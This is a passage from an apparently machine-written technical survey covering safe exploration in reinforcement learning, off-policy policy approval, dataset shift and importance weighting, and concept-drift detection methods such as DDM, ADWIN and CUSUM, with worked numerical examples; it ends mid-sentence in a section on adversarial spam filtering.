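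### Reachable sets

When the plant's equations are known, an engineer can calculate which states still allow a crash to be avoided. Ian Mitchell, Claire Tomlin and colleagues developed numerical methods for this in the early 2000s. The calculation starts from the crash states and works backwards to find every state from which a disturbance could force a crash, whatever the controller does. As in H-infinity control, the problem is treated as a game between the controller and the disturbance. The learner may take any action outside this set, provided that an override applies the correct safe action at the boundary.

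Suppose the delivery robot drives at 10 metres per second and its brakes slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop, so the override brakes when an obstacle is 10 metres ahead. On ice that halves the braking force, the robot hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. The guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed limit. Assuming larger disturbances would cover the ice but leave the robot less room to explore in dry weather. Computation is another limitation, because the work needed for a calculation on a grid of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

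Jeremy Gillula and Tomlin applied reachability to safe learning in 2011, for linear systems with bounded disturbances. A better model enlarges the region that an engineer can certify, and a larger region lets the learner collect more data to improve the model. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) therefore alternate between calculating the region and updating the model. They prove that the region only grows, that the model only becomes more precise, and that both converge. On classic control tasks, their method took a few rounds and violated no constraints. It does not require fixing the model's uncertainty in advance, but the initial set of possible models must still include the true one.

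### Smoothness

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems that have no known equations but where similar choices usually have similar results. SafeOpt makes repeated decisions that don't change the state of the world. Each decision x has an unknown value f(x), which the algorithm can measure with some noise, and it must never choose a decision whose value is below a threshold h.

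The user supplies a set of decisions known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L, the most that f can change per unit of distance. If ℓ(x) is a lower confidence limit on f(x), then another decision x′ is safe when

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between them. Suppose the robot is learning how fast to take a bend and must stay at least 10 centimetres from the kerb. At 5 metres per second the clearance is at least 30 centimetres, and each extra metre per second costs at most 10. Speeds up to 7 are then safe. If a trip at 7 shows a clearance of at least 24 centimetres, the limit rises to 8.4.

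SafeOpt estimates f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every decision. It narrows the decisions it has certified to those that might be the best or might allow it to certify new ones, then tries the one with the largest margin of error. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every decision SafeOpt tries is safe and it eventually comes close to the best decision that any safe method could reach. It will not find a better decision that is separated from the certified ones by unsafe decisions.

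Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal injuries, where the goal was to choose patterns of electrical stimulation. An ordinary algorithm soon made unsafe choices in both cases. Its fourth recommendation to one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the safety threshold. SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations. In the spinal study, however, the researchers fitted the smoothness model to 351 stimulations that experimenters had already carried out, a record that a new therapy would not have.

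If f is less smooth than assumed, SafeOpt can certify a dangerous decision. For example, if a robot's tyres suddenly lose their grip at 6.5 metres per second, SafeOpt could certify 7 metres per second as safe, and the robot would hit the kerb on its first trip at that speed.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety as the agent's ability to return from the states it visits. A Markov decision process (MDP) is ergodic if some policy can get from any state to any other. Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity and favour unfamiliar states, because under that assumption the agent can recover from any mistake. The assumption fails for systems such as helicopters, which cannot recover from a crash.

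Their agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs that might be the true one. It follows an exploration policy from a home state until a random recall time T, then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets home after recall at T) ≥ δ,

where the probability covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the true MDP.

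Suppose the delivery robot has a 1% chance of being recalled before each trip, and that only a crash can prevent it from getting home. If it always takes the fast route, it gets home with probability 0.01/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50%. If it takes the fast route once and the slow one from then on, the probability is about 99%. The risk depends on how often the policy uses the fast route, so the route can't be classified as safe or unsafe by itself. For this reason Moldovan and Abbeel rejected definitions of safety based on sets of safe states or actions, including those used in reachability methods.

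They also required one return policy for the whole belief. If there are two possible maps, each with a different way home, an agent that doesn't know which map is right won't know which way to take.

Planning with the average of the possible models is also not enough. Suppose a rover has to climb a slope to get home. It can either always climb the slope or never climb it, and the probability that it always can is 0.8. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get up eventually. In reality, there is a 20% chance that it is stuck forever.

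Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel made the problem solvable by using the average model after all, with a penalty for uncertainty:

σ(s, a) = Σₛ′ E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ],

where P is the uncertain transition probability and p is its average. The penalty is zero for a transition the agent knows and negative otherwise. They proved that the penalised calculation never overstates the chance of getting home. For the slope, σ is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32, and the calculated chance v satisfies

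v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v,

which gives v = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the method doubles the risk of failure from 20% to 40%. It is overcautious, but in the safe direction. The full procedure is:

1. Find the best return policy in the penalised average model, and record the chance v(s) of getting home from each state s. This is an ordinary MDP.
2. Find the exploration policy that maximises the reward plus a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, subject to a penalised chance of return of at least δ. This is a constrained MDP, which a linear program can solve.
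3. Take one action, update the belief with what the agent observes, and return to step 1.

Their first experiments used grids in which every square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could move down any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of neighbouring squares. On randomly generated grids, the safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the squares than ordinary explorers, because the ordinary ones soon dropped into places they could not leave.

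The second experiment simulated a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, using satellite height data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps by the drop in its height map's entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
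|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover with no return requirement quickly got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the other rovers learned more than twice as much. A rover that planned for a 0.98 chance of return in the unpenalised average model did as badly as the one with no requirement. The results come from one area of Mars, but they show that caution can make exploration more productive where mistakes are permanent.

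The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's belief. The rover's belief covered only heights and slopes, so the guarantee would not protect it from loose sand. The published algorithm also resets home to the agent's current position each time it replans. The permitted 2% risk therefore applies afresh to each plan, and the risk over the whole mission could be much higher. Getting home is a narrow idea of safety, since a robot can injure someone and still return to its depot. Later work on side effects used reversibility to measure an agent's impact on its surroundings.

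*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined this requirement with SafeOpt's smoothness assumption. Its algorithm needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's but handles only deterministic environments. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to environments where actions have uncertain results, though it still uses a Lipschitz constant to certify new states as safe. The safety proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise relies on an initial set of known safe states and a limit on how much safety can change between neighbouring states.

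### Approving a new policy from old data

An organisation that already has an acceptable policy can use its records to test a replacement before running it. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to calculate a lower confidence limit on a new policy's expected return from data that other policies produced. The method in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) adopts a new policy only if this limit is at least as high as a chosen baseline, usually the current policy's performance.

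The estimate uses the same reweighting as the New York tax system. Each recorded return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is multiplied by

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

so runs that the new policy would produce more often count for more. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return, provided that the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one might take.

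If many candidate policies were tested on the same data, a bad one would eventually pass by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of error, testing two policies can raise the chance of a mistake to 10%. Thomas and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no new policy.

They compared three ways to calculate the lower limit. A concentration inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, but it gives a very cautious limit. Student's t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. The bootstrap estimates the distribution by resampling the data and usually gives the highest limit of the three, though its error rate can exceed the chosen one. On Mountain Car, a standard problem where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the concentration inequality method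 needed 900 recorded runs to find an improvement, or 400 with a technique that kept candidates close to the old policy. The bootstrap method could find improvements after as few as 50. In repeated use on Mountain Car, fewer than 0.6% of approvals were mistaken, against a permitted 5%, and there were no errors on a small grid problem or in a simulation built from a large company's advertising data.

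Suppose the delivery robot's current policy takes the fast route half the time and the candidate policy always takes it. The candidate's advantage is 0.45 per trip on a scale from −100 to 10, and the weights add a lot of noise, so the t-test would need about 160,000 test trips for an even chance of approving the candidate. If approved, the candidate would crash twice as often as the current policy. Thomas and colleagues define safety as expected return above a baseline, which protects an organisation against a drop in average performance but not against rare disasters.

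Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues first claimed that the chance of approving at least one bad policy was at most 2δ over any number of rounds, where δ is the permitted error per round. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ for k rounds in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, and added that the true risk may be lower. At 5% per round, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

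The calculation also assumes that the new policy will run in the same environment that produced the records. Thomas and colleagues warned that their guarantees are only approximate when this is false, and noted that advertisers commonly retrain their policies daily because users' behaviour changes.

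## Training data that differ from the data in use

Advertisers who retrain a policy every day are responding to dataset shift, which equally affects systems that only make predictions. The right correction depends on what has changed.

### What can change

The joint distribution of inputs and outputs has two factorisations:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the pedestrian detector received more night-time images in use, but the correct label for any given image did not change. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same, as when an epidemic increases the share of patients who have a disease but does not change its symptoms. P(y | x) can also change by itself, for example when readers start to consider a newsletter spam after once wanting it. Researchers call this concept drift when it happens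 over time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses these three categories for today's large models.

Suppose a clinic's model predicts illness from a single input, fever. Of the patients in the training data, 10% were ill. Fever occurred in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, so a patient with a fever had a 50% chance of being ill. Now the share of patients with a fever rises from 18% to 50%. If the cause is an epidemic, this is label shift. Half of all patients are now ill, and a patient with a fever has a 90% chance of being ill. If the cause is a nurse who has started sending feverish patients to this clinic, this is covariate shift, and the chance is still 50%. The new inputs are identical in both cases, so the clinic needs labels or knowledge of the cause to tell which probability is correct.

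In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Amos Storkey recommends thinking about causes. Smoking habits influence the risk of lung cancer five years later, so a smoking ban that changes those habits should not change P(y | x), the probability of cancer given a person's habits. Illness causes fever, so a change in the rate of illness changes the probability that someone with a fever is ill. Storkey warns that a model of P(y | x) can do well while conditions stay the same and still be the wrong kind of model once they change.

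### From wage surveys to machine learning

Economists encountered this problem in surveys of women's wages, which record wages only for women who have jobs. Women with low wage offers are more likely to stay out of work. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the resulting bias like the error from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. His correction first estimates each woman's probability of working. It uses that probability to calculate how far the unobserved influences on wages should differ, on average, between working women like her and all women like her. This quantity is then added to the wage regression as an extra variable. The simple version assumes that the unobserved influences are normally distributed.

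Selection produces the different kinds of shift. The distribution in the sample is proportional to

P(selected | x, y) P(x, y).

Selection that depends only on x produces covariate shift, and selection that depends only on y produces label shift. In Heckman's problem, selection depends on the wage even among women with the same x, so the relation between x and y differs between the sample and the population.

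In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied the case in which only the inputs differ, named it covariate shift, and proposed weighting the training examples to correct for it. Machine-learning researchers held a workshop on the subject in 2006, which led to the 2009 book. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed the subject in 2016 under the name distributional shift.

### Importance weighting

Let p be the distribution of inputs in training and q their distribution in use. The expected loss in use is

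Σ q(x) P(y | x) L(f(x), y) = Σ p(x) P(y | x) [q(x)/p(x)] L(f(x), y),

where both sums run over all inputs and outputs. The right side is an average over the training distribution in which each loss has the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The step is only multiplication and division by p(x), but it requires p(x) to be positive wherever q(x) is, and it assumes that P(y | x) is the same in training and in use. Under label shift the weights are q(y)/p(y) instead. The New York tax system used the same device to judge a new policy from old records, with actions in place of inputs.

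Take the pedestrian detector again, with new numbers: 90% of its training and test images show day and 10% show night, and it errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. The measured error is 3.8%, but it becomes 11% in use, where half the images are from the night. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for day and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night, and the weighted estimate is

0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 1% + 10% = 11%.

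The correction has a price, because most of the estimate now rests on a few night images. A common measure of that price is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With 900 day images and 100 night images, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, which gives an effective sample size of about 360. This rule of thumb ignores where the errors occur. Here they occur mostly at night, where the weights are large, so the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 200 images collected in use.

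Engineers can also use the weights in training, by minimising the weighted loss. Weighting matters when the model is too simple to fit the true relationship. Suppose a model must predict a car's braking distance with a single number, and the car needs 10 metres on dry roads and 20 on ice. If 90% of the training roads are dry and the rest are icy, the number with the smallest average squared error is 11. If half the roads in use are icy, the best number is 15, which training gives when dry roads have a weight of 0.56 and icy roads a weight of 5. A model that takes the road surface as an input predicts 10 and 20 with or without weights.

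Storkey therefore argued that covariate shift alone is no reason to change a good model of P(y | x). In his view, weighting mainly saves computation, because a simple model can be fitted mostly to the region where it will be used. His argument requires a model flexible enough to represent the true relationship and enough data to fit it in that region. Weighting also makes the fitted model more variable. A chapter by Takafumi Kanamori and Shimodaira in the same book gives a criterion for choosing how strongly to weight.

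### Estimating the weights

The detector's weights were easy to calculate because only the mix of day and night changed. For raw images, the obvious method is to estimate p(x) and q(x) separately and divide q(x) by p(x), which Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) called naive in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*. Densities of inputs with many variables are hard to estimate, and a small error in p(x) becomes a large error in the ratio wherever p(x) is close to zero. Several methods instead estimate the ratio directly from training inputs and unlabelled inputs collected in use.

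Kernel mean matching is the subject of a chapter by Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009), *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching*. It chooses weights that make the weighted training inputs resemble the new inputs on average. If φ(x) is a list of features, the method minimises

‖ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²,

where the xᵢ are n training inputs and the x′ⱼ are m inputs from use. The weights must lie between 0 and a chosen maximum and average about 1. If φ recorded only whether an image shows night, its average would be 0.1 in training and 0.5 in use, and weights of 5 and 0.56 would make the two equal. In practice φ is a very long list, possibly an infinite one, so that matching every average forces the weights close to the true ratio. The algorithm never writes the list out, because a kernel function supplies the products φ(x)·φ(x′) that it needs. Gretton and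 colleagues found the largest and most consistent gains when the fitted model was simpler than the data might suggest, which agrees with the braking example.

Sugiyama and colleagues' method, KLIEP, builds w(x) as a sum of bumps centred on inputs from use, with non-negative heights. It chooses the heights that maximise the average of log w(x′ⱼ) over the inputs from use, while keeping the average weight of the training inputs at 1. This makes w(x)p(x) as close as possible to q(x) in relative entropy. For the detector, it means maximising 0.5 log w_day + 0.5 log w_night subject to 0.9 w_day + 0.1 w_night = 1, which again gives weights of 0.56 and 5. The engineer can choose the width of the bumps that gives the highest average log w on inputs from use held back from the fit.

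The weights can also come from a classifier trained to tell whether an image is from training or from use. An image's weight is the odds the classifier gives that it came from use. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from each source, those odds should be 5 to 1 for a night image, because night images are five times as common in use as in training.

### Where weighting fails

Mohri's lecture slides *Advanced Machine Learning* list two conditions for correcting sample bias: every input that occurs in use must be possible in training, and the labelling function must be the same in both settings.

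Even when the first condition holds, the weights can become useless. If only one of the 1,000 images shows night, its weight is 500 and the effective sample size is 4. The estimated error at night is then either 0% or 100%, because it depends on a single image. If there are no night images, weighting cannot help. Shifts in several features compound. The day-and-night shift divides the effective sample size by 2.8, so five independent shifts of that size would reduce it from 1,000 to about 6. Engineers often cap large weights, which makes the estimate less variable but brings back some of the bias. With the night weight capped at 2 and the total rescaled, the detector's estimated error is about 7% instead of 11%.

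Unlabelled data from use can show that the inputs have changed, but checking the second condition, that the right answers have stayed the same, requires labels. Suppose the people who labelled the training images did not count scooter riders as pedestrians, but the detector's buyer does. The images in use could have the expected mix of day and night, and the weights would be correct, yet the estimate of 11% would be too low because it would leave out the riders the detector ignores.

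### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced the assumption of identical labelling with a weaker one, that some single model does well in both settings. Let S be the source domain, which supplies the training data, and T the target domain, where the model will be used. For every classifier h in a class H,

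ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

where ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the two domains.

The source error ε_S(h) is the only term that ordinary training reduces.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the two sets of inputs differ for the classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some share of the inputs in S and some share in T, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between these shares across all pairs. It excludes differences between the domains that could not affect any classifier in H, and engineers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. In practice they use a simpler, related measure. They train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the worse it does, the smaller the divergence.

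The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. When λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, and the learner cannot use source data to find one that does well on the target. Estimating λ requires labels from the target domain, so without them the assumption that λ is small cannot be tested.

For the pedestrian detector, two classifiers in H might disagree on every night image and on no day image. Their rates of disagreement are 0.1 in training and 0.5 in use, so half the divergence is 0.4. If the best joint detector errs on 1% of day images and 5% of night images, λ is 1.4% + 3% = 4.4%. The bound is 3.8% + 40% + 4.4%, or about 48%, while the true error is 11%. With finite samples, the bound includes another term for estimating the divergence. Even for a simple class (VC dimension 10, a standard measure of flexibility),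 with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain and 95% confidence, that term alone is 57 percentage points. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for predicting the error.

It did suggest building better models by converting inputs into features on which the two domains look alike. This reduces the divergence but can increase λ if the conversion discards information the classifier needs. A detector whose features omit all differences between day and night might also miss pedestrians in dark clothing.

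Ben-David and colleagues analysed learners that have a few labelled examples from the target domain as well as labelled source data. These learners minimise αε_T + (1 − α)ε_S, where ε_T and ε_S are the errors measured on the target and source examples and α is between 0 and 1. A higher α reduces the effect of the difference between domains but makes the learner depend more on the small target sample. In their sentiment classification experiments, intermediate values of α did better than using source data alone, using target data alone or weighting all examples equally.

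### Weighting and deep networks

When a simple model can't avoid making errors, the importance weights on its training examples determine where it makes them. A large neural network can fit every training example, so the weights have much less effect on it. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the weights still mattered by training networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs and reducing the loss for one class by factors of up to 256.

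The weights had a large effect early in training, but it faded. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a network labelled "dog" had no clear relation to the weights used to train it. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, against 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% is the agreement between majority votes of nine networks each, which removes some random variation. Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, presumably because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

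Theory had suggested this result. If a linear network can separate the classes perfectly, it can always lower its loss further by scaling up its parameters. Earlier work had proved that as the parameters grow, its decision boundary approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each one is weighted. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a fuller theoretical account.

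Stopping training early preserves some of the weights' effect. Engineers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, while in Byrd and Lipton's test the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. A penalty on large parameters also restored part of the effect, but the penalty's strength then determined how much the weights mattered, and nobody had a principled way to set it. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions, so subsampling may be an alternative to weighting where data are plentiful.

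Byrd and Lipton weighted classes, as one would for label shift, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about weights for covariate shift. Their finding also applies only to training, so an engineer can still use weights to estimate a finished network's error, and the detector's corrected figure of 11% would be just as valid.

### Benchmarks up to 2021

Many tests of robustness used artificial changes, such as added noise or recoloured digits. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, including new hospitals, new camera traps and new code repositories. It compared standard training with three methods designed for shift. CORAL pushes the network's features towards the same averages and correlations in every domain. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO minimises the loss in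 the worst domain, much as a robust planner optimises for the worst model. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the ten datasets.

| Task | Without the shift | With the shift | Best of the three methods, with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Land use from satellites, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
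| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

The special methods clearly helped only on the comments, where the training data included every group but the model did badly on some of them. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe the image and text networks of 2020 and 2021. They also make harmful shifts look more common than they are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops and left out others where a real shift made little difference.

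Koh and colleagues also pointed out that performance can drop between two test sets because the second is harder for any model. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed wheat heads are harder to count. Where they had enough data, they isolated the effect of the shift by keeping the test set fixed and comparing a model trained on other regions with one whose training data included the new region.

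### Shift in 2025 and 2026

Models trained on much of the public web have made the older benchmarks hard to interpret. CLIP, a 2021 model that learned from web images and their captions, did well on sketches and paintings, which researchers had used as unfamiliar test images for models trained on photographs, but CLIP's training data contained many such pictures. When *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on data restricted to one style, much of the apparent ability to generalise disappeared.

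In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued that a standard set of image corruptions is no longer new to models trained on web data, because blur and compression artefacts are common on the web. They designed six distortions meant to be new even to these models. The distortions were difficult for models including GPT-4o and Gemini, yet the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Older claims that machine vision is far more brittle than human vision under distortion are therefore out of date, at least for tests of this kind.

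Results on other kinds of data are less favourable. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine large pretrained models for tabular data on loan repayment, lead in children's blood and voter turnout. They report that the probability of a model ranking a random positive case above a random negative one fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 under shift, and that models which did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data. The evidence is modest, partly because the familiar test set for loans had only 278 cases, few enough for chance to move the score by about 0.03. The familiar and shifted scores also came from different test sets, so some of the drop may reflect harder cases. Loza and colleagues write that every model did worse on every dataset, but they also mention models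 that improved slightly.

Detectors of AI-written text fail more clearly on unfamiliar data. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a detector on nine of a benchmark's ten subject areas and tested it on the tenth. Whichever area was left out, the detector was much less accurate on it than on the areas used in training. Training on several benchmarks together helped, but the detector still performed far worse on a benchmark left out of training than on those included.

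Newer work also counts more kinds of change as a shift. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, separates changes made before a task begins from those that occur while the robot is working. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a test of a language model defines a distribution over prompts, answer formats, scoring rules and judges, and a change in any of them can invalidate the score. RLHF has a similar problem when a reward model must score answers unlike those it was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends continuous monitoring because a single benchmark score cannot cover conditions that change after release.

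## Detecting change in a stream of data

If the correct answers arrive soon after a deployed model makes its predictions, the model's errors can reveal concept drift, a change over time in the relation between input and output.

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues describe several forms of drift in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (2013). Drift is sudden when engineers replace a sensor in a chemical plant with one calibrated differently, and incremental when a sensor slowly wears out. It is gradual when a news reader takes up a new interest but keeps returning to the old one for a while. It is recurring when an old relation comes back, as fashions do. A single odd reading is an outlier and requires no adaptation, but a learner that has just made a mistake can't immediately distinguish an outlier from the start of drift.

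### Learning to forget

Schlimmer and Granger's *Beyond incremental processing* (1986) illustrates this difficulty with the weather. Low air pressure sometimes comes before rain and sometimes doesn't, which is noise. But a good sign of rain may become a poor one for months after a volcanic eruption, which is drift.

Schlimmer and Granger's program, STAGGER, describes a concept with logical conditions such as "small or circular". Each condition has two weights, one for how strongly a match suggests a positive example and one for how strongly a mismatch suggests a negative one. A condition can fail by matching negative examples or by missing positive ones. STAGGER treats further failures of the usual kind as noise, but when the kind of failure changes, it brings back conditions it had discarded and searches again. In one test it learned three successive definitions of the same concept, and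 its accuracy fell after each change and then recovered. Because its weights depend on counts of past examples, STAGGER gives up a well-practised definition more slowly than a newly learned one. Schlimmer and Granger pointed out that people and animals do the same.

Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996) attributes drift to conditions that affect the right answer but are missing from the inputs. The meaning of "mild weather", for example, differs between Siberia and Central Africa. Their FLORA programs learn from a window of recent examples and forget the rest. A short window lets them adapt quickly but may hold too few examples for a reliable model, while a long one makes them adapt slowly. FLORA2 therefore shortens its window by 20% when recent accuracy is low and falling, or when its description of the concept has become too complicated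 for the examples it covers. FLORA3 also stores old descriptions and tries them again when the context seems to change, which helps when earlier contexts return. FLORA4 tolerates noise better.

No method can track every kind of drift. If the correct rule switched at random between "always yes" and "always no" after each example, past examples would not help predict the next answer.

By the time of the 2013 survey, such methods were common, but Gama and colleagues noted that different communities had developed similar strategies independently and under different names. One of their examples is Stanley, the driverless car that won a long-distance off-road race in 2005. Its vision system learned the colour of drivable ground as it drove, adjusting its colour model when the light changed slowly and replacing parts of the model when the road surface changed abruptly.

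### The Drift Detection Method

A learner that always forgets old examples throws away useful data whenever the world is stable. It can instead wait for evidence of change. The Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* in 2004, applies the idea of a factory control chart to a model's error rate. After i predictions with an error rate of pᵢ, the standard deviation of that rate is

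sᵢ = √( pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i ).

The method repeats four steps:

1. When the correct answer to a prediction arrives, update p and s.
2. If p + s is the lowest so far, record the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start storing examples. If the error then falls back, treat the warning as a false alarm.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, declare drift and train a new model on the examples stored since the warning.

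Suppose a model has made 1,000 predictions with 5% errors. Then s_min is 0.0069, and the alarm level is 0.05 + 3 × 0.0069 = 0.0707. The error rate now jumps to 15%. After 157 more examples, the overall error rate is 0.0636 and its standard deviation is 0.0072, so their sum reaches the alarm level. By then the model has made about 24 new mistakes, against 8 at the old rate. The warning came after 73 examples, which leaves about 85 for training the new model. (This assumes that errors arrive at exactly the stated rates. In practice the delay would vary.)

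Gama and colleagues tested the method on eight artificial streams with 1,000 examples of each concept. On a stream based on STAGGER's test, it cut a decision tree's final error from 26.5% to 1.6%. On the one stream with gradual drift, it roughly halved the tree's error but lowered a neural network's only from 23.3% to 22.5%. A perceptron, which can only draw a straight boundary, gained little on most streams and did slightly worse on three. The method raised no alarm on census data collected at a single point in time. This is encouraging, but one stable dataset is weak evidence of how often false alarms occur.

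### ADWIN

The Drift Detection Method averages over all predictions since the last alarm, so a long stable period dilutes the new errors. ADWIN, from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, compares older data with newer data instead:

1. Add the latest result to the window, as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction.
2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and compare their averages. Do this for many possible splits.
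3. If the averages differ by more than ε for some split, drop the older part.

With n = n₀ + n₁ results in the window, the threshold is

ε = √( ½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) ).

ADWIN's threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to stray by chance. If the error rate has not changed, the chance that ADWIN drops data at any given step is below δ. (The formula printed in the 2013 survey gives a threshold smaller by a factor of √2, which is too small for Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee this.) ADWIN saves memory by storing summaries of blocks of results instead of every result.

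The table shows how many examples each method needs after the error rate jumps from 5% to 15%. ADWIN uses δ = 5%, and errors again occur at exactly the stated rates.

| Stable examples before the jump | Drift Detection Method | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 157 | about 1,580 |
| 10,000 | 452 | about 730 |
| 100,000 | about 1,390 | about 800 |

ADWIN is very slow in the first case because its threshold is set for the highest possible variance, and rare errors have low variance. A test that used the actual variance would be faster. However, a long history before the change barely slows ADWIN, while the Drift Detection Method takes longer the more data it has seen at the old error rate.

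### Delay against false alarms

Any detector can react faster if its user accepts more false alarms. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page devised in 1954, shows the trade clearly. It keeps a running score g and updates it after each prediction:

g ← max(0, g + x − a),

where x is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and a is an allowance. The test raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold b. With a = 0.1, the score tends to fall when the error rate is 5% and to rise when it is 15%.

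At b = 2, the test detects the jump to 15% after roughly 30 examples on average, but on a stable stream it raises a false alarm about once in 340 examples. At b = 4, the delay is roughly 70 examples and false alarms occur about once in 6,000. Doubling the threshold roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 18 times rarer. The best setting depends on how much harm the extra mistakes do during the delay and how much it costs to retrain a model unnecessarily. Because of the allowance, the score still tends to fall if the error rate rises only from 5% to 9%, so the test can take a long time to detect the change.

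### An opponent who adapts

Data can change because a sensor wears out, or because someone is trying to defeat the model, as when spammers rewrite messages to get past a filter. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argued that methods for concept drift were not enough in the second case, because those methods do not allow the change in the data to depend on the classifier. They modelled spam filtering as a game.

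The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It blocks a message if its words' scores add up to more than a threshold. In the main experiment, the spammer gained 20 for each spam message that got through and lost 1 for each word added to it. Suppose a message is 5 points above the threshold, and the available words most typical of legitimate mail subtract 1.5 points each. Adding four of them gets the message through for a net gain of 16, so the spammer adds them.

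A filter that knows these costs can work out the spammer's best move, A(x), for any spam message x. When a message x′ arrives, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

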